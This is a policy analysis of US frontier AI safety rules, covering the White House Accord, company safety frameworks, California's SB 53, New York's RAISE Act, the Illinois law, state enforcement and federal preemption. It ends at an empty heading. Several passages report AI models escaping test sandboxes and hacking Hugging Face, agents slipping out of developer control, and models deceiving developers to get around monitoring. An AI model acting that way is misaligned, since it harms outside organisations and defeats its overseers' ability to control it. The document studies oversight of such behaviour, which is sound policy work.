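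The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific about how companies should check themselves. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
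2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

An outside auditor for every company would be a considerable advance on frameworks that mostly leave the judgment to insiders. But the accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories accepted that the measures might eventually become law, but they didn't commit anyone to passing such a law.

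The accord's contents reflect the series of incidents that preceded it, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments or got into other organizations' computers. The risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems in unintended ways. It does not require auditors to check whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent.

In November 2026, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and The Next Web reported a safety group's complaint that it has no means of enforcement. Neither main promise is specifically about harm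 to consumers, though a government could ask for a broad reading of "serious incidents".

### Who can stop a launch

A safety framework depends on the people who apply it, and in most companies those people are executives with a commercial interest in the launch. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes Google's reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". At Meta, the Chief AI Officer reports to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors. That would include the members of the independent board committee he agreed to in the White House Accord.

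OpenAI has the strongest formal check, a set of commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI began as a charity, and that year it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company in which investors could hold ordinary shares. The attorneys general, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop this, but they let it proceed in return for the commitments.

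Under these agreements, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order additional safeguards or halt the release of a model or AI system, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

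The committee's powers extend beyond the risks covered by the Preparedness Framework. They are not limited to weapons, hacking and self-improving AI, so the committee could halt a chatbot update for making users dependent. The attorneys general were clearly concerned about such harms too. They wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 about the safety of children using ChatGPT, and California's agreement commits the company to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

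It is much less certain that the committee would use its power this way. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect. The committee can halt a release only if it learns of the problem in time, and part-time directors depend on what executives tell them. A *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

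### Fast rules and their authors

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can change them quickly. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still doesn't include it. When readers pointed out unclear wording in Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the company corrected it by 2 April. A legislature would rarely amend a law that fast. Voluntary rules can also serve as a trial run for legislation. According to GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for the frontier laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Companies also sometimes hold back products without a legal order, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

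The drawback is that a company can rewrite the rules that bind it. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were minor or made the policy stricter, such as one giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve outside reviewers. Others loosened it. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it did this to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This may well be right, but a company with an outside regulator would have had to convince the regulator.

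On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's protections, not from a few employees who might steal the model.

Anthropic has been open about its freedom to revise its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the policy's rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company "has always had the ability to revise" it, even if many people had taken it for a binding promise. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework".

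SB 53 now limits this freedom somewhat by requiring large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Critics accuse OpenAI of breaching this duty with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have dropped persuasion from its framework under that rule too, since it published both the change and an explanation.

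## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to legally require safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of SB 53. All three laws require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but none lets a state agency block the release of a model because it is too dangerous.

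*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that rules written too early may not work, but waiting could expose people to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about those precautions and gives officials some means of checking it. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

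### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model).

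Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer, so SB 53 places no duties on it, however many users the app has.

Nearly every duty concerns catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that involves weapons, crimes by an AI or loss of control, and that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

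### What SB 53 requires

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the company's protections, its use of outside assessors and its security against theft. California doesn't set the thresholds or choose the protections, so a company with lax ones can comply by publishing and following them. *Trust but Verify* identifies how detailed a framework must be as one of the questions for officials to settle.

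Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in their existing model cards or system cards.

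SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a report. The developer therefore has a good deal of control over which modifications need one.

A model can pose dangers before release, while the company's own staff are using it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

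All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
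4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

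This list is narrow and has already missed a prominent case. OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack was apparently excluded because a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, and a hack that only exposes data does neither. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) by amending it "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

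SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The last set of duties protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

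However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed this group. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a catastrophic danger that involves no lawbreaking has much weaker protection.

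Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in that amount about every 13 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and users have no private right of action. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish a transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

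### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2025 bill would have required large developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. The resulting amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole text with one close to California's and dropped the duty to adopt appropriate safeguards.

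The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

New York also requires a large frontier developer to register by filing a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but doesn't cover the model's safety. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A developer that doesn't file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day.

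A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law. The office may write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature. California gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to add duties.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on 6 July 2026. Its most important addition is a yearly outside audit, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York lawmakers had passed an audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but it was dropped during negotiations that involved "heavy industry influence" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

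The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company follows its framework, but doesn't assess whether the framework is strict enough. The auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

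The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The start date for transparency reports is less clear. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028. But the subsection on these reports has no separate date, which suggests that they begin when the law takes effect in 2027. The difference matters little in practice because California already requires almost the same report.

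| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
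| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws have nearly identical compute thresholds, revenue thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk. John Bailey compares them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

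### Adding a memory and a flirtatious persona

Suppose a large frontier developer gives its free chatbot a long-term memory and a flirtatious persona. Its engineers do this by writing new hidden instructions and connecting the chatbot to a store of past conversations, without training the model further. Users come back more often, and some fall in love with the chatbot.

The company must keep following its published framework, which covers catastrophic risks. A flirtatious persona doesn't obviously raise the risk of a weapon or a cyberattack, so the company has nothing new to do under the framework unless it has promised to reassess its models after changes of this kind.

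The model isn't new, so the company must publish a transparency report only if the model is "substantially modified". The company could reasonably say it isn't, since the weights are the same. A regulator might reply that the law never mentions weights in this context and that memory changes what the chatbot can do. But SB 53 leaves the company to explain how it decides, and a company thinking about catastrophic risk would have little reason to count a persona as a substantial modification.

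A consumer feature doesn't change the quarterly summaries, because they concern catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.

**Incident reports.** If a user becomes dependent on the persona and dies by suicide after months of conversation, the death could count as the third kind of incident, loss of control causing death, even though one death is far short of a catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. The company would not have lost control if the persona behaved as its designers intended. If the persona ignored its instructions and encouraged the user to die, a lawyer could argue that the company had lost control, though this would stretch the usual meaning of the phrase. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a user telling the chatbot about a plan to die tonight does not trigger it.

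If the company advertises the persona as good for lonely people without evidence, SB 53's ban on misleading statements won't apply, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk or the company's frontier AI framework. Consumer protection law might apply to it.

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 don't protect a designer who warns the attorney general that a chatbot's persona is making teenagers dependent. The designer probably isn't a covered employee, and the danger isn't catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the designer if the persona appears to break some other law.

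The answers in New York and Illinois are much the same. The company's disclosure statements list its owners and contacts, which haven't changed, and the company has no extra duty for the Illinois auditor to examine.

A transparency report would be harder to rule out if engineers fine-tuned the existing model on romantic conversations instead of just writing new instructions. The weights would then change, and the computing power used for fine-tuning would count towards the model's total. The company's criteria would still determine whether the change was substantial. If those criteria concerned dangerous capabilities, the fine-tuning would probably not meet them.

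Now suppose the company launches the same feature with a new frontier model. The company must publish a transparency report by launch day, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also follow its framework when it reviews those results and decides whether to release the model. If it promised to test whether the model could help someone with biological weapons but skipped the test, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

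The persona would still get little scrutiny. The company would have to list the model's intended uses, which might include companionship, and any general restrictions, such as a minimum age. It would not have to test whether users became dependent, or publish the results if it did. It could also launch the model with a neutral persona and add the flirtatious one a week later, in which case the report would probably never mention the flirtatious persona.

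### The harms most users face

The example supports the common objection that these laws miss the harms users are most likely to suffer. A typical ChatGPT user is unlikely to be near an AI-assisted biological attack, while OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. California's legislators listed consumer protection among the aims in SB 53's findings, but they included no duty that deals with emotional attachment.

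Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that an earlier version of the RAISE Act wrongly treated models as the place to prevent harm. He was writing about weapons, where he thinks the real risk is access to dangerous materials. That is a weak reason to ignore models, because a state can restrict those materials and also require developers to test their models for weapons knowledge. His argument applies better to consumer harm, where a chatbot's memory, personas and notifications matter as much as its model.

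Supporters of the frontier laws can reply that separate risks need separate laws, and states do regulate other risks separately. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 243 on companion chatbots, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes SB 53 as part of a wider trend in which some states target frontier models and others target uses such as companionship and mental health treatment.

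This reply is right about who should be covered. A compute threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks because the most capable models are the most likely to help build a weapon. Applied to companion chatbots, it would exempt every small company that rents its model, including some that depend most on emotional attachment. Emergency officials are also the wrong people to receive reports about lonely users. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a duty to report every user with explicit signs of suicidal planning would have produced more than a million reports a week, making any report of a stolen model easy to miss.

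Even in a separate law, lawmakers could require the operator of a large chatbot to publish a framework for user well-being, summarize its tests of each major update, report serious incidents and hire an auditor. All of these duties already exist for catastrophic risks, and the costs would be similar. A companion chatbot law that requires only a label and a suicide hotline number gives the public much less information than SB 53 does.

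The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws, which require companies to disclose information and leave investors to judge it. Professional analysts read those disclosures for investors, but few people will read a system card before using a free chatbot. Disclosure would therefore help chatbot users mainly if journalists, researchers or regulators acted on it.

### Cost and a patchwork of rules

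Industry groups say the state laws already demand too much. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

The enacted law doesn't support this complaint. Only large frontier developers need an audit, and even a $5 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold just 1% of its revenue. Start-ups don't have to hire an auditor, though they might pay a little more for the models they rent if developers pass on the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do need audits, were not part of the industry campaign against the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center.

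A patchwork of state laws is a more serious concern. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, warns that a company could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity, each with its own definitions, deadlines and enforcers. Start-ups would again find this hardest. Kudon also objected that Illinois had broken with the idea of three states following the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation.

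So far, the three laws are closer to a shared standard than a patchwork. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the first two "minor but meaningful" and think their convergence matters more. All three states list the same ten topics for a framework, so one document can serve all three. A company can also meet all three deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine therefore describes the laws as a "de facto national compliance standard" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to lawmakers' estimates reported by Dougherty (2026), the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so few developers could afford to avoid them.

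*Patchwork or Consensus?*, from the Institute for Family Studies, counts 276 enacted state bills connected with AI, but only a few concern frontier models. The others include research budgets and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

State requirements could still multiply. New York's new office may add reporting duties that California lacks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Companies can handle a stricter deadline in one state by meeting it everywhere, but conflicting requirements would be harder to handle. For example, if two states required different audit methods, a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same framework.

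## Enforcement of the frontier laws and the federal challenge to them

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, in November over the safety of its models, but he based the suit on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, although Congress hasn't passed a national law to replace theirs.

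### From complaint to penalty

A case under SB 53 starts when someone notices a breach. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with the reports it issues at each launch, but they can't see how it tests or uses models internally. The state depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and the risk summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services for that information. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through records requests, but the office must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027.

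The attorney general can then serve an investigative subpoena, which demands documents or testimony before any lawsuit. If the company does not fully comply, the attorney general can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

In court, California's Attorney General must show that the company more likely than not violated SB 53. To show that a company ignored its framework, he must prove what the framework required and that the company didn't do it, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. A company accused of making a misleading statement can argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 has no such defence for failing to follow a framework.

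Under SB 53, a judge sets the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, but it isn't clear how to count violations when a company skips a safeguard for several months. The law doesn't give the attorney general power to have a model withdrawn or a test stopped, so he needs another law to get such an order.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

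The dispute is about when the framework requires the safeguards. The Midas Project reads it as requiring them for any model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the existing wording "ambiguous" and promises to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

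OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was weak because it had no robust test and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as "High" for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence of the dangerous ability as sufficient.

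OpenAI did monitor all internal use of its Codex models that went through its standard software, and it took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to act against the company's wishes. But the monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

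The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the accusation has led to no known penalty. If a court accepted OpenAI's explanation, developers would have a reason to write vague frameworks and explain them at launch. Even if the court rejected it, the penalty might be low for an honest drafting mistake.

### The states respond to the July hack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face. The first joint response from the states came from 15 Republican attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. None of the 15 states has a frontier law.

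In their letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and warned that courts could punish it for destroying evidence. They demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers and asked it to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were under control. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could lawfully refuse to stop the tests. But the attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, which many of them can enforce without an AI-specific law.

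California Attorney General Bonta went further, announcing a formal investigation in September and serving a subpoena on 30 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). He was not satisfied with OpenAI's answers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's lawsuit, in which Bonta alleged that OpenAI had sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

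Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models securely and under constant monitoring, while ignoring or missing signs that its safeguards were failing. OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

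OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### The laws in California's complaint

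The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. A later passage, quoted in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026), also describes the legal basis as consumer protection laws and public nuisance.

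SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, failing to follow them would also breach SB 53.

Bonta had good reasons to choose the older laws. Under SB 53 he could win only a penalty, but in this case he is asking the court for:

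- an order to stop the alleged unlawful practices
- an order to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove the danger to the public
- up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants
- repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly
- surrender of any profits from the violations.

The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every five minutes at its third-quarter pace. But California courts can also count individual misleading communications, an approach that left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. It could also be very expensive for a company that has made safety promises to an audience as large as ChatGPT's.

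To win on deception, Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but he doesn't have to prove intent. This may be easier than proving nuisance, which requires substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for those customers but far from a threat to the whole community. Bonta argues that the same failures could endanger any service that depends on a computer or the internet, so the nuisance claim rests largely on future risk.

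Private groups are also trying to use the Unfair Competition Law. A few days before California sued, the non-profit Public Citizen and three other groups drew up a complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they can't reliably control. The groups want a court order, not money. As private plaintiffs, they must show that they themselves lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to Bonta.

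Even if granted in full, the orders California seeks would mainly change how OpenAI develops and tests models. The case doesn't concern ChatGPT's personality, memory or advertising. Eight other states have sued over what the chatbot says to its users.

### A gap in SB 53 and OpenAI's proposal to fill it

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the July hack, which injured no one. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

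The public would have learned little from a report to the state, because the report would have gone to emergency officials in confidence. California requires companies to tell people when hackers steal their personal data, but there is no similar rule for a company whose own AI does the hacking.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, leaving very little time to pass it.

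Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, thinks new rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from competitors. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that smaller developers would have to pay for monitoring staff and technology that OpenAI already has. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Lawmakers could largely avoid this problem by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers.

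### Who has the staff to check

A state needs people who can read a technical safety report and tell whether it leaves something out. California divides this work between the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general, while New York is setting up a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Developers will share the cost of the New York office, so its budget should be less exposed to cuts elsewhere in the state. The office could also use its power to write rules to close a gap like the one in SB 53, as long as the rules stay within the RAISE Act. It has no record yet because the act isn't in force.

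*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report, concludes that California must ensure companies report enough about serious incidents and must strengthen the network of experts who can evaluate models. It also warns that the state isn't ready for AI that fully automates AI research, and identifies practical problems, including how to decide which incident reports need attention first.

Few people do this work, and California's government and AI companies compete for them. One of the report's writers now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

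### The dismissed researchers

With so few outside experts, the state relies heavily on employees to speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

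Safety researchers are the employees most likely to qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. But the protection covers only reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A researcher who reported only to METR, an outside organization, would probably have no claim under SB 53, even if every warning was correct.

The researchers would have a much stronger case if they had first raised the same dangers internally. If they could show that those warnings contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

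Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports to approved outside evaluators. Companies would object that evaluators often see trade secrets, and that an employee shouldn't decide alone what to share. But both SB 53 and the White House Accord rely on outside evaluators, who can do little if employees are afraid to talk to them. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI.

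### The federal orders

While states were writing these laws, the federal government was trying to stop them. Its strongest tool is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025, some members of Congress proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The California Attorney General and others opposed this, arguing that states can respond more flexibly to a fast-changing technology. The Senate removed the proposed ban in July 2025.

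President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

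The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but the order has not stopped the frontier laws. SB 53 took effect on schedule. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month of the order, and Illinois passed its own law seven months after that.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can override a state law. The same limit applies to the executive order on AI that followed in June 2026. To win in court, the task force would have to show that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that California is regulating commerce in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised elsewhere.

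A free speech claim may be more dangerous to the frontier laws, since nearly all their duties involve disclosure. xAI is making such a claim against another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A district court refused to block that law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed. A win for xAI could weaken "all kinds of transparency laws across the nation", according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

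The federal government's Super Intelligence Force has also begun to demand notices of safety incidents. California can fine a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, but the Force can't fine a company for failing to report unless a statute backs its demand. The two systems could eventually be combined, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

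### Can the government stop a release?

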